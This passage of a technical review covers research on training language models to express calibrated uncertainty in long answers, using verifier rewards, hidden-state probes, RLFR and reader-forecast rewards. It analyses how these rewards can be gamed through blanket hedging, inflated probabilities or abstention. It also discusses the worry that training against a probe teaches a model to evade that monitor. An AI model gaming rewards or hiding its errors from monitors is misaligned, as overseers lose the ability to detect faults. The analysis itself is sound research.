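The abstentions were therefore selective, but the paper does not show that they were calibrated, because the model stated no probabilities and the paper reports no calibration error or AUROC. The reward also sets no sensible threshold for abstaining. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 1 for an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer, so "I don't know" always scores at least as high as an attempt. A model that maximised this reward alone would never answer a question unless it was certain. Presumably the model kept answering because of the penalty for drifting and because the researchers stopped training when any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The balance between answers and abstentions thus depends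 on how far training went, and a longer run might have led to much more abstention.

### How these rewards treat a hedge

Chen, Asai and colleagues write that the trained models acknowledge uncertainty about specific facts in long answers. However, neither their paper nor the BALTO paper reports how many claims the models hedged or how well stated confidence matched the truth of individual claims. The main text of *Learning to Reason for Factuality* doesn't report these figures either.

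The reward rules still allow some guesses about what a model would gain from hedging a false claim.

| Method | Likely result of hedging a false claim | Closest published measure of caution |
|---|---|---|
| FSPO | The sentence may count as neutral and escape the sign correction | Length of the response |
| BALTO | The wrong words get the same penalty and the hedge gets none | Share of answers with fewer claims |
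| All-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues | The answer may earn the full reward | Abstention on short questions, number of claims |
| Reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Depends on whether the claim extractor keeps, strips or skips the hedged claim | Numbers of supported and unsupported claims |

Blanket hedging is the greatest risk with the all-or-nothing reward. Its verifier deducts the point only for a clear contradiction, so an answer could keep the point by putting "may have" in every claim.

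The published results can't rule this out. If the model that extracted claims for the evaluation skipped hedged statements as impossible to verify, the counts would exclude them. The fall from 30.0 to 13.6 claims per biography could then be partly due to the trained model adding "may have" to claims it still makes. Counting hedges in the biographies from before and after training would show whether that happened.

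## Experiments that take the reward from the model's hidden states

The verifiers in the previous section judge a model's text from the outside, but some of the same information may already exist inside the model. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate a property, such as the chance that the token belongs to an error. If a probe can detect wrong claims, a trainer could use it to teach the model to flag only those claims.

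### Training a probe on marked errors

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on long answers about people, court cases, medicine and other factual subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, marked the names, dates, citations and similar details in each answer and labelled them as supported or unsupported. Details that it could not verify counted as errors.

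The simplest probe calculates *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *h* is a token's hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the sum to a probability. A stronger version also trains small adapters inside the model.

The labeled spans often cover more text than the errors. If "born in 2002" is wrong, the error may be only in the last two digits. The training loss therefore has two parts. One compares every token with its label, and the other uses only the probe's highest probability in each marked span. Under the second part, a false span needs only one token with a high probability, while every token in a supported span must have a low one. The weight shifts from the first part to the second during training, so the probe gradually learns which word signals the error.

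The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. *Semantic entropy* is a comparison method that samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings vary.

| Method | AUROC, long answers | Errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate | AUROC, trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

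In a long answer with 80 correct details and 20 wrong ones, the best probe at this setting would catch about 14 of the wrong ones and also flag 8 correct ones. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may actually be errors by Claude, the annotator. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The probe appears to do more than flag the kinds of detail that are often wrong, such as dates. Its AUROC was broadly similar within each category of detail, whereas a probe that flagged every date would score 0.5 on dates. But it may not be measuring the writing model's own uncertainty. Probes trained on one model detected errors in other models' text with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, and Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly pick up features that the models share. The obscurity of a subject could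 be one such feature.

It is hard to get the probe's information by asking the models. When asked whether a sentence from their own long answer contained a hallucination, the models had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68, and fine-tuning them for this task helped only marginally. This gap between the probe and the models' own judgments is the best argument for taking a training signal from hidden states.

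### Answering only when the probe is quiet

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to decide when a model should answer. On SimpleQA, they stopped the model as soon as any token's error probability passed 0.5 and replaced the answer with an abstention. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76% to 19%.

Wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% of all questions, and correct answers fell from 21% to 10%. About 80% of the withdrawn answers were wrong, compared with 72% if the system had withdrawn answers at random. Treating each withdrawal as a prediction that the answer was wrong gives an AUROC of 0.64, far below the 0.98 on trivia questions. The difference arises partly because a single cut-off discards information and partly because the trivia set contained only questions that the model had answered correctly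 five times out of five or not at all. The researchers call the loss of about half the correct answers impractical.

The probe did not change the model's wording in this test, but training a probe can have that side effect. Llama-3.3-70B became more cautious in several printed examples after training with adapters, a probe on the final layer and only a weak constraint to preserve its original behaviour. Asked for the name of a referee, the original model confidently gave a wrong one. The adapted model also gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. In a medical example, its advice was safer but less detailed. Nothing in the training rewarded hedges, so these examples suggest that learning to detect errors can also change how a model writes. They are anecdotes, though, and nobody counted how often the adapted model hedged true claims. The weak constraint also made responses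 to general requests worse, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained this way winning only 34% of comparisons with its original version.

### Maintain, retract or correct

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, turned probes into a reward. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) and tested it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. It works in four steps:

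1. The model writes a long answer. One probe locates each checkable claim, and a second estimates the chance that the claim is false.
2. If that chance is at least 0.7, the system opens a separate conversation. It tells the model that a grader has flagged this claim in a student's answer and asks it to *maintain*, *retract* or *correct* the claim.
3. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. Both read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the reply.
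4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

In a biography of Edda Marwick, a retraction might read "She taught at Leeds... now that I think about it, I'm not sure where she taught." A correction would replace Leeds with Durham. A retraction is a form of hedge because it lowers the stated confidence in one claim without changing the others. However, it can't express different degrees of doubt. The model gives no probability and is instructed not to hedge within the reply.

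All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check claims and replies. The researchers estimate that using Gemini directly as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

Unlike the span-level penalties of the previous section, RLFR rewards the reply, which averages about 180 tokens, and does not penalize the wrong words in the original answer. Any change in the model's ordinary answers is therefore a side effect of learning to handle flagged claims.

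### What the reply earns

The payoffs show what the model should learn to do with a flagged claim.

- **Maintain** earns 0.
- **Correct** earns the probe's estimate that the correction succeeds, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. If the correction is less specific than the original claim, it earns at most 0.65.
- **Retract** earns 0.65 × (*s* − *λ*), where *s* is the probe's estimate that the retraction succeeds and *λ* is an adjustable handicap. The bracket stays between 0.1 and 0.95.

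An unreadable reply loses 0.2, and one that is too vague about what it changes earns 0.

Suppose a retraction of "Leeds" would get *s* = 0.7. With no handicap, the retraction earns about 0.46, so the model should attempt a correction only if the probe would score the correction higher. With a handicap of 0.2, the threshold drops to about 0.33. The researchers wanted 60% corrections and 40% retractions, so *λ* rises when retractions exceed 40% and falls when they are rarer. The balance between the two is therefore a design choice and is weak evidence of how much the model knows.

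Maintaining a claim, even a true one, is never the best choice, because any readable and specific challenge earns at least 0.065. The reward probes could not correct for this because they were trained only on replies to false claims, which included no examples of a true claim being wrongly withdrawn.

The paper's table of detailed results averages over three random seeds. Each flagged claim gets one reply, and the original answer stays unchanged.

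| Training steps | Flagged false claims fixed | Flagged false claims retracted | Flagged true claims maintained | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% | 17.5 |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% | 17.5 |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 0.3% | 17.3 |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% | 15.8 |

By the end of training, the model challenged nearly every true claim that the monitor had flagged by mistake, so its caution was blanket within the set of flagged claims.

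The loss of judgement is smaller than it looks, because the original model showed little to begin with. It maintained 37% of the wrongly flagged true claims and 39% of the false claims in the training data. The two sets are not strictly comparable, since true claims that trigger the probe are probably unusual. Still, whether the original model maintained a claim seems to have had almost nothing to do with whether the claim was true. If nearly nine in ten flagged claims are false and the model can't distinguish them from the true ones, challenging all of them is a sensible policy.

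In the second row, after 60 steps, the model retracted half of the flagged false claims and corrected almost none. Retracting is easier than correcting, and *λ* started at zero, so the model probably learned to retract first and moved towards corrections as the handicap took effect. During that early phase, its ordinary answers contained as many false claims as before training.

### Where the 58% comes from

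Prasad and colleagues report that the full system, which includes the trained model, the monitor and a selection step, reduces hallucinations by 58%. In the selection step, the model writes 32 replies to each flagged claim, and the system keeps the highest-scoring reply of the most common type. The system then inserts that reply into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
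|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With replies inserted into the running text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After settling the flagged claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

In the last row, the researchers subtract 3.1 false claims that the replies resolved and add 0.9 true claims that the replies wrongly challenged. A retracted claim counts as resolved even though its false wording stays in the text, so this part of the "reduction" is largely flagged errors.

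Inserting the replies contributes most to the reduction. Once the text contains "actually, let me check that" and a correction, the model makes fewer false claims afterwards. The researchers suspect that the inserted replies change the model's beliefs in context. Much of this effect needs no reinforcement learning. The untrained Gemma, with the same monitor and its own replies inserted, already achieved a reduction of about 31%. Fine-tuning it on the labelled replies instead gave 39%, in a single run. Without the monitor, a user of the trained model would get only the 10% reduction.

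### How selective the flags are

With inserted replies, the monitor had a recall of 0.56 and a precision of 0.85, far above the error rate of about 16% in these answers. It flagged roughly 2% of the claims that were not labelled false. The earlier formula for binary flags therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.77.

These flags are quite selective, but the selectivity comes from the two monitoring probes, which determine where the model has to reconsider. The model did not learn to choose those places itself.

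Of the false claims that the monitor caught, the model fixed 22%, correctly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The system missed 4.2 of the 9.6 false claims in an average answer, so the reader gets no warning about nearly half of the errors. It fixed 1.2, retracted 1.9 and mishandled 2.3.

Many of the mishandled claims probably come with some kind of warning, but the warning can cast doubt on the wrong thing. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, the model had invented names for the parties in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court tax case. Its retraction suggested that the case itself did not exist. In about 3% of answers with inserted replies, an early mistake of this sort disrupted the rest of the answer. In one, the model wrongly said it did not know the case it had been asked about, then kept alternating between discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

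Some fixes are also more useful than others. The model invented a motorway accident, with an exit number and a date, when asked about causes of severe blood loss. The correction replaced the accident with general causes such as internal bleeding. Gemini graded this as fixed, and the corrected text is true, but it is vaguer and supplies no missing fact.

### Whether the rest of the answer became more cautious

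The claim counts give some evidence that the model did not reduce its errors just by saying less. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 before training. Since false claims fell by 1.8, other claims must have risen by about 1.6, so the model did not simply drop its errors.

With inserted replies, the count fell to 59.1, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to the model becoming more cautious in context. This caution seems to have been selective, since answers had 8 fewer false claims on average and about 3.5 more other claims, although some of the additional claims may come from the inserted corrections. The other claims also include those that Gemini could not confirm or refute, which made up about 12% of the training data. A model that replaced false claims with uncheckable ones would look better on these figures without being more accurate.

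The claim counts don't measure hedging, because Gemini was instructed to extract anything that someone might be able to verify. "She probably taught at Leeds" counts as a claim, just as "She taught at Leeds" does. Unchanged counts therefore rule out large-scale omission but do not show that the unflagged text is calibrated. The prompts also make hedging less likely, because when the researchers collected the training answers, they added a request for as many specific details as possible, partly so that the model would commit to details instead of hedging.

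Two other comparisons give indirect evidence about the wording. In a blind test of 999 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, using criteria that included specificity and completeness. Heavy blanket hedging would probably have lowered that figure. The researchers also measured how far training had shifted the model's next-word probabilities. By the paper's averages, the shift was 24% to 31% larger on false claims than on supported ones, with a lot of variation between answers. This modest difference may not reflect what training taught, because models tend to be less sure of their next word where they make things up, which leaves more room for the probabilities to move.

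Gemini labelled the training data and also graded most of the results, which raises the same concern as BALTO's reused verifier. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate.

### Training against a probe

Many safety researchers object to using a probe as a reward. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong post about the company where Prasad and colleagues work, describes the worry. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds something bad in its hidden states, the model may learn to do the same thing in a form that the detector misses. The developers then lose both the good behaviour and their way of noticing that it is gone. A model trained this way for factuality would still invent employers and dates but no longer show the internal signs of doing so.

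Prasad and colleagues reply that the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can raise its score only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own hidden states. Separate checks on readability and substance limit what that text can be. They argue that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but concede that this might change with more training.

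The results so far fit this answer. The share of replies that Gemini judged successful rose from 17% to 52% during training, so the model was not merely collecting higher scores from the probe. The reward probes also chose equally good replies whether they read the frozen model or the trained one. Goodfire's own post on the method, *Features as Rewards*, presents being able to keep using the probe as a monitor as one of the method's main advantages. The paper reports that the monitor caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's.

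That last comparison is a mild test, because the reward gave the model no incentive to avoid being flagged. Penalising each claim according to the monitor's estimate would create that incentive, and would be closer to a span-level penalty than RLFR is. Even with a frozen probe, training could still favour phrasings that the probe scores as safe. These might include hedges, whether or not the hedged claims are doubtful.

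## Training a model so that its readers predict well

The rewards described so far depend on a verifier's or probe's judgement of the text. Band and colleagues instead reward a model for how accurately a reader can make predictions after reading its answer. A hedge raises the reward if it improves those predictions and lowers the reward if it worsens them. Their 2024 experiment is one of the most direct attempts to train calibrated hedging in long answers, and several later methods use parts of it.

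### Calibration in the reader's forecast

Band and colleagues call a model *linguistically calibrated* if the forecasts readers make from its text are calibrated. A *forecast* gives a probability to each possible answer to a question. For example, someone who has read a model's paragraph about Edda Marwick may later need to know where she taught, and use what they read to give Leeds a 60% probability and Durham 40%.

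This definition doesn't require a list of hedge words. "She taught at Leeds or Durham" contains no "probably", but a reader may reasonably assign each university a 50% probability. The definition also makes calibration depend on the reader and the questions, not just the model. If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%, the same biography may be calibrated for only one of them.

The strictest version of the definition requires every probability in the forecast to match how often that answer is correct, so universities that readers consider 40% likely should be correct 40% of the time. A weaker version, *confidence calibration*, applies only to the answer the reader thinks most likely. Band and colleagues train for the strict version but measure the weaker one with *reader ECE*, the expected calibration error of the reader's top answers.

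### From forecasts to decisions

The researchers chose this definition because people use what they read to make decisions. Suppose an editor can print Marwick's employer or leave it out. Printing the wrong university does 1 unit of harm, leaving it out does 0.3 units, and printing the right one does none. The editor should print the name when the probability that it is correct is above 70%.

If the editor's forecasts are calibrated, about 20 of 100 employers given an 80% chance of being correct will be wrong. The penalty is then about 20 points for printing them all and 30 for leaving them all out. But if only 60 of the 100 are correct, the penalty for printing them rises to 40, and the editor's rule leads to the worse choice.

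Band and colleagues prove two guarantees for choices between giving an answer and saying "I don't know". If the reader's forecasts have confidence calibration, the reader can calculate a policy's average loss before learning any of the answers. The reader's average loss is also no higher when they act on the forecasts using the actual penalty for saying "I don't know" than when they act as if that penalty were different. Both guarantees assume perfect calibration, so a low reader ECE is only an approximate sign that they hold.

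The guarantees also don't make a forecast informative. Suppose a model gives every employer it names a 63% chance of being correct, and 63% of them are. The editor would leave them all out, for an average loss of 0.3. Suppose another model has the same overall accuracy, but half of its claims read as 96% likely and half as 30% likely, and those probabilities are also accurate. The editor would print the first half and omit the second, for an average loss of 0.17. Both models have a reader ECE of zero.

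### Eight answers and a summary

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce expressions of doubt that a model never produces, as Jha and colleagues found with "I don't know". Band and colleagues therefore started with *summary distillation*, which teaches the model to state its confidence. They used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

For each question, they had another model write a request for a paragraph on the subject. Llama 2 answered the request eight times, and Claude 2 merged the eight paragraphs into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If Leeds appeared in six of the eight paragraphs about Marwick and Durham in the other two, the summary might give Leeds a 75% chance and Durham 25%. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 to write such a summary directly from the request.

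Independent work provides some support for sampling first and summarising afterwards. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can describe the range of answers they would give to a question. Even reasoning models struggled to do this directly, but summaries of sampled answers were faithful.

Claim frequency measures how consistently a model repeats itself, so it is a good guide to truth only if the model's errors vary. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, used the same signal without any training. On TriviaQA, frequency alone gave GPT-4o a calibration error of 0.006 but an AUROC of only 0.62. Frequency was a poor measure of truth on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the calibration error was between 0.38 and 0.51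 for three small models. Abbasli and colleagues blame confident mistakes, but their other figures seem to imply that nearly all of these claims counted as correct, in which case the models were underconfident.

### Rewarding the probability of the true answer

The second stage, *decision-based reinforcement learning*, adjusts the model's confidence to match the facts. The model writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original trivia question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the true answer. This reward is a proper scoring rule, so it favours honest forecasts.

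Using people or Claude as readers throughout training would be slow and expensive. Band and colleagues had Claude make forecasts for 20,000 questions and trained two smaller models to imitate it:

1. *Answer extraction* lists every answer that the paragraph offers to the question.
2. *Probability assignment* gives each listed answer a probability based on the paragraph. Any answer that isn't on the list gets zero.

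The second model scores each answer separately, so the probabilities may not add up to 1. Without a correction, the policy could learn to write paragraphs that make the surrogate reader give 100% to several rival answers. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for any difference between the sum and 1:

reward = log(probability of the true answer) − 5 × |1 − sum of probabilities| + 5.

The constant 5 at the end does not change which forecast is best, but the researchers found that it reduced reward hacking. They replace any probability below 0.0001 with 0.0001 because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The formula above leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

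Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to Marwick having taught at Leeds and 0.4 to his having taught at Durham. The table applies the formula to six things the model's paragraph could convey.

| Forecast from the paragraph | Reward if Durham is right | Reward if Leeds is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds 60%, Durham 40% | 4.08 | 4.49 | 4.33 |
| Leeds 60%, Durham 30% | 3.30 | 3.99 | 3.71 |
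| Leeds 100% | −4.21 | 5.00 | 1.32 |
| Leeds 100%, Durham 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Durham 100% | 5.00 | −4.21 | −0.53 |
| No employer mentioned | −9.21 | −9.21 | −9.21 |

The honest forecast scores highest. Without the formula's penalty for the sum, the fourth row would have scored the maximum of 5 whichever university was right. With the penalty, inflating the probabilities always loses more points than it gains.

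The last row shows the main difference from span-level penalties, which a model can avoid by leaving out the answer. Here, leaving it out scores worse than getting it wrong, because the reader cannot assign any probability to the truth.

This reward also prevents the reward hacking that Tan and colleagues found with the plain Brier score, in which a model gives a nonsense answer with almost no confidence. Such an answer gets a low reward here because it still leaves the true answer with a probability near zero.

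However, the reward covers only the claim that answers the trivia question. A paragraph about where Marwick taught may also mention her birthplace and her mosses, but no question tests those claims, so the reward is the same whether the model hedges them well or badly. If the model is calibrated on them too, it must have learned that from the summaries or generalised from the main claim.

### Results on four sets of questions

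The researchers compared this model with one they call Factuality RL, which they trained from the same Llama 2 on the same trivia questions, but with a different reward: a prediction of whether the paragraph contained the right answer. This reward applies to the whole response, so the experiment does not test span-level penalties. The two models also started reinforcement learning from different fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, only one of which had learned to state confidence.

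The table gives accuracy, then ECE. Claude acted as the reader except in the second row. Jeopardy has quiz questions, SciQ has science exam questions, and BioASQ has biomedical questions written by experts. The last row covers individual claims in biographies.

| Test | Factuality RL | Summary distillation only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% / 0.367 | 61.0% / 0.166 | 64.7% / 0.108 |
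| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% / 0.404 | 57.4% / 0.163 | 60.1% / 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% / 0.359 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 65.7% / 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% / 0.439 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 56.9% / 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% / 0.620 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 38.9% / 0.342 |
| Biographies, by claim | 39.9% / 0.601 | 44.5% / 0.301 | 46.8% / 0.266 |

On all four sets of questions, the fully trained model was about as accurate as Factuality RL and much better calibrated. Better calibration therefore didn't reduce accuracy, at least for the claim that answered the question. The model could not improve these scores by avoiding a question, because the researchers counted that as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

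Much of the improvement in ECE over Factuality RL comes from expressing any doubt at all. Factuality RL doesn't state its confidence, so the researchers set it at 100% for every answer, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. On TriviaQA, a model that put "63% sure" on every answer would have had a much lower ECE without distinguishing doubtful answers from reliable ones. The assumption of 100% is reasonable, since human readers of the Factuality RL paragraphs nearly always reported full confidence.

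Summary distillation, the first stage, accounts for about four fifths of the reduction in ECE on TriviaQA. Before any reinforcement learning, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on paragraphs without confidence statements had an ECE of 0.388. With summary distillation it was 0.166, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.108.

The researchers also tested the summaries themselves, by sampling eight paragraphs for each test question and having Claude merge them.

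| ECE with Claude as reader | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight samples and a summary for each question | 0.112 | 0.104 | 0.295 | 0.374 |
| Summary distillation only | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.313 | 0.389 |
| Both stages | 0.108 | 0.088 | 0.213 | 0.342 |

Distillation lost some of the summaries' calibration, and reinforcement learning more than recovered it. The largest gain over the summaries was on SciQ, where claim frequency was a poor guide to accuracy. Reinforcement learning should produce this kind of gain, because its reward depends on the true answer and not on how often the model repeats a claim.

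The method also compared well with GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time. When asked for probabilities without any examples, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.212 on TriviaQA, barely better than the 0.220 it had without that request. Adding example summaries lowered its ECE to 0.119. GPT-4 was right far more often than Llama 2, so the similar ECE means only that the smaller model's stated confidence matched its own accuracy about as well.

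### How much the confidence varied

The ECE could be low because the model attaches similar confidence to every answer. Band and colleagues checked for this with reliability diagrams, which plot the average accuracy of answers at each level of confidence. A model that gave every answer 65% confidence would appear as a single point. The diagrams for TriviaQA cover a wide range of confidence, and accuracy stays close to it throughout. Answers that sounded doubtful were therefore wrong more often, so the hedging was not blanket.

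How useful this is also depends on how many answers fall at each level. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 90 with 70% confidence, five with 100% and five with 20%, and is perfectly calibrated at all three levels. Its diagram would have points from 20% to 100%, all on the diagonal, but its AUROC would be only 0.59. Band and colleagues' tables include accuracy and ECE but no measure of discrimination.

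The examples in the paper suggest that the model tended to reuse a few percentages. Of the eight randomly chosen answers to quiz and science questions, five gave a percentage for the leading answer: 70% in three, 75% in one and 50% in one. One of the answers at 70% was wrong. The sample is far too small to estimate the distribution, but the test results raise a similar concern.

The average confidence on a test can't be higher than the accuracy plus the ECE. For the fully trained model, this limit is between 73% and 78% on every row of the results table that uses Claude as the reader, while accuracy ranges from 39% to 66%. If the calibration errors came mainly from overconfidence, the model was about equally confident on trivia, which it often got right, and on biomedical questions, which it mostly got wrong. It may have learned how sure to be on trivia in general without learning to lower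 its confidence in a less familiar field. The mean confidence for each test would show whether this happened, but the tables don't include it.

When asked about tanagers, a family of birds, the model put a statement of confidence in every sentence, including "I believe a tanager is a type of bird". It was "50% sure" that they are known for their singing. The useful information is in the differences between "certain", "75%" and "uncertain", as with Model C earlier. An evaluator who only records whether each claim has a hedge would miss these differences, and the answer would look like blanket hedging.

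The same habit can help when the model's first guess is wrong. When asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, Factuality RL confidently answered the Maxim machine gun. The other model gave 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the machine gun and 25% to the silencer, which was the right answer. The first two options overlap, so the percentages don't form a sensible forecast, but a reader would still learn that the silencer was a serious possibility.

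### Biographies, and Rory Byrne

The researchers then asked the models for biographies of 500 people, although neither stage of training had included biographies. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims, removed subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It read percentages directly and converted phrases to percentages using a table from an older study of human readers, in which "possible" means 30% and "likely" means 75%.

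This test matters most for long answers because it covers every factual claim in the text. The fully trained model had an ECE of 0.266, compared with 0.601 for Factuality RL. The reliability diagram again showed that claims with higher confidence were more often true, though the fit was looser than on TriviaQA. An ECE of 0.266 is still large, and giving every claim the same 47% confidence would have brought it to about zero.

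The diagram also pools claims from all 500 biographies, so some of the variation could come from the model hedging everything about obscure people and little about famous ones. That would not help a reader find the doubtful claims within one biography.

In the paper's Rory Byrne example, confidence did vary within a biography, with mixed success. Byrne is a South African engineer who designed Formula One cars for Benetton and Ferrari. The model trained with factuality RL wrote a fluent career history in which he joined Williams in 1981 and left for Ferrari in 1994, with no sign of doubt. The fully trained model wrote the following claims, shortened here.

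| Claim | Stated confidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| He is a British engineer | "I believe" | false |
| He was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren | 75% | right about Ferrari only |
| He designed cars for teams like Williams, Benetton and Lotus | 50% | right about Benetton only |
| He was born in Ireland or Scotland | "uncertain whether" | neither |
| He won multiple design awards, including the Loeb Award | 90% | the Loeb Awards are for business journalism |
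| He had a profound impact on Formula One | "certain" | fair, but vague |

A reader would at least check the list of teams, whereas Factuality RL's version gives no reason to check it. However, the model gave its highest percentage to a prize that Byrne could hardly have won. It also attached single percentages to lists of teams, so it's unclear whether 75% applies to Ferrari, to McLaren or to both. And "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" still implies that he was born in one of the two.

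The last claim in the table is typical, since most of the model's printed answers end with a claim that uses the word "certain" or "confident", for example that a book is beloved by generations of readers. Claude would have removed the most subjective of these claims before scoring but kept the broad factual ones.

On biographies, the model's claims after summary distillation alone were more accurate than those of Factuality RL (44.5% against 39.9%), although it had received no reward for being right. Band and colleagues found this surprising and attribute it to a larger share of less precise claims that are still objective and correct. The same cause probably explains part of the seven-point advantage after both stages. Vaguer claims can also lower the ECE, because they make high confidence easier to justify. The paper does not report how many claims each biography contained or how specific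 they were, so the effect of vagueness can't be separated from that of better calibration.

### What the readers were asked to do

Both Claude and the human readers had instructions to ignore what they already knew about the answer. This isolates the effect of the text and suits cases where people depend heavily on the model. But most readers know something about the subject. An editor who has read elsewhere that Marwick worked at Durham will combine that with "60% Leeds", and the resulting forecast may or may not be calibrated.

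The human test was also closer to reading comprehension than to prediction. Crowdworkers saw the question, the true answer and the paragraph. They reported the highest probability the paragraph gave to any answer, and whether that answer was correct. They were told to take the wording literally, and the practice examples all used clear numbers. Since they could see the true answer, they never had to decide how much to trust the model.

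Selection may also have made the human results look more like Claude's. Of 117 applicants, 15 passed two rounds of tests, and the researchers later removed five of those, along with their labels, because their agreement with Claude had dropped sharply. Even so, human and Claude readings of the fully trained model's confidence correlated at only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between pairs of people on a small subset. The human ECE of 0.116 is therefore good evidence that careful readers can infer roughly the right confidence from the text, but weaker evidence that ordinary readers would make better decisions.

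Simulating only one reader is a limitation in training too. If half of all readers take a phrase to mean 50% and half take it to mean 90%, and such claims are true 70% of the time, the phrase is calibrated for the average reader but misleads everyone. Yeh and colleagues address this by scoring a range of readings. Their measure, *faithfulness divergence*, calculates how much a reader's belief would have to shift on learning the truth and gives more weight to wordings that readers interpret alike. A phrase that everyone takes to mean 90% therefore scores worse on a false claim than one that readers interpret in different ways. Band and colleagues' model largely avoids the problem by writing percentages, and they suggest future models could adapt their wording to particular groups of readers.

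### Later tests of the idea

Much of the later work applies similar rewards to short answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines correctness with a Brier score and reports much better calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions not in the training data. *LACIE* (2024) replaces the forecast with a simulated listener who accepts or rejects an answer. After training, human listeners accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones as before. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) trains a separate forecasting function for decisions based on retrieved documents and reports better decisions and calibration.

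*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tests the part of the method that spreads probability over several answers. It compares ways of stating confidence, both with prompting alone and after reinforcement learning. With prompting alone, models that had to give a probability for each candidate answer were better calibrated than models that gave one answer and one confidence level. This supports Band and colleagues' choice of format, independently of their reward.

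*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) identifies a difficulty in training models that write their confidence as a number and learn from a single reward. Such a model may write 60% in one sample and 80% in the next with no change in what it knows, which adds noise to the training signal. The paper argues that no change to the reward can remove this noise as long as the model samples the number as text. The argument should also apply to Band and colleagues' model, which writes its percentages as text, and perhaps more strongly, because one reward covers a whole paragraph with several percentages.

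In *CALIBER* (2026), models state their confidence before and after reasoning. When the researchers trained all the rewards together from the start, the first estimate collapsed to a handful of values early in training and never recovered. It stayed varied when they trained it alone beforehand, for 400 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Reader ECE might not reveal such a collapse, so anyone repeating Band and colleagues' experiment with a newer model would also need to report the spread of the stated percentages and the AUROC.

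## Training a confidence level for each claim

Band and colleagues' reward covers only one claim per answer. The methods in this section check every claim or sentence and train the model's confidence in each one. Some show the reader that confidence as a hedge or a number, while others use it to decide what to leave out. None of them applies a span-level penalty to only the wrong words, but they show what a model can learn when its confidence has its own training signal.

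### Hedging one claim at a time

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways hedging can go wrong in a long answer. *Uncertainty suppression* is a model's tendency not to hedge at all. *Uncertainty misalignment* is hedging that doesn't match what the model knows, such as doubt about a fact it could have given correctly. The method has one training stage for each problem.

The training data start from the model's own answers. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, checks them against retrieved passages, and rewrites false ones as statements of doubt. If "Marwick taught at Leeds" were false, it would become "I am not sure where Marwick taught." GPT-4o then joins the claims into fluent text. It also writes a bad version of each answer, which expresses doubt about true claims and states false ones plainly.

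In the first stage, the model learns to imitate the good versions. The second stage uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers instead of scores. The good version counts as better than the original answer, and the original as better than the bad version. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(*β* [log(π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋))]).

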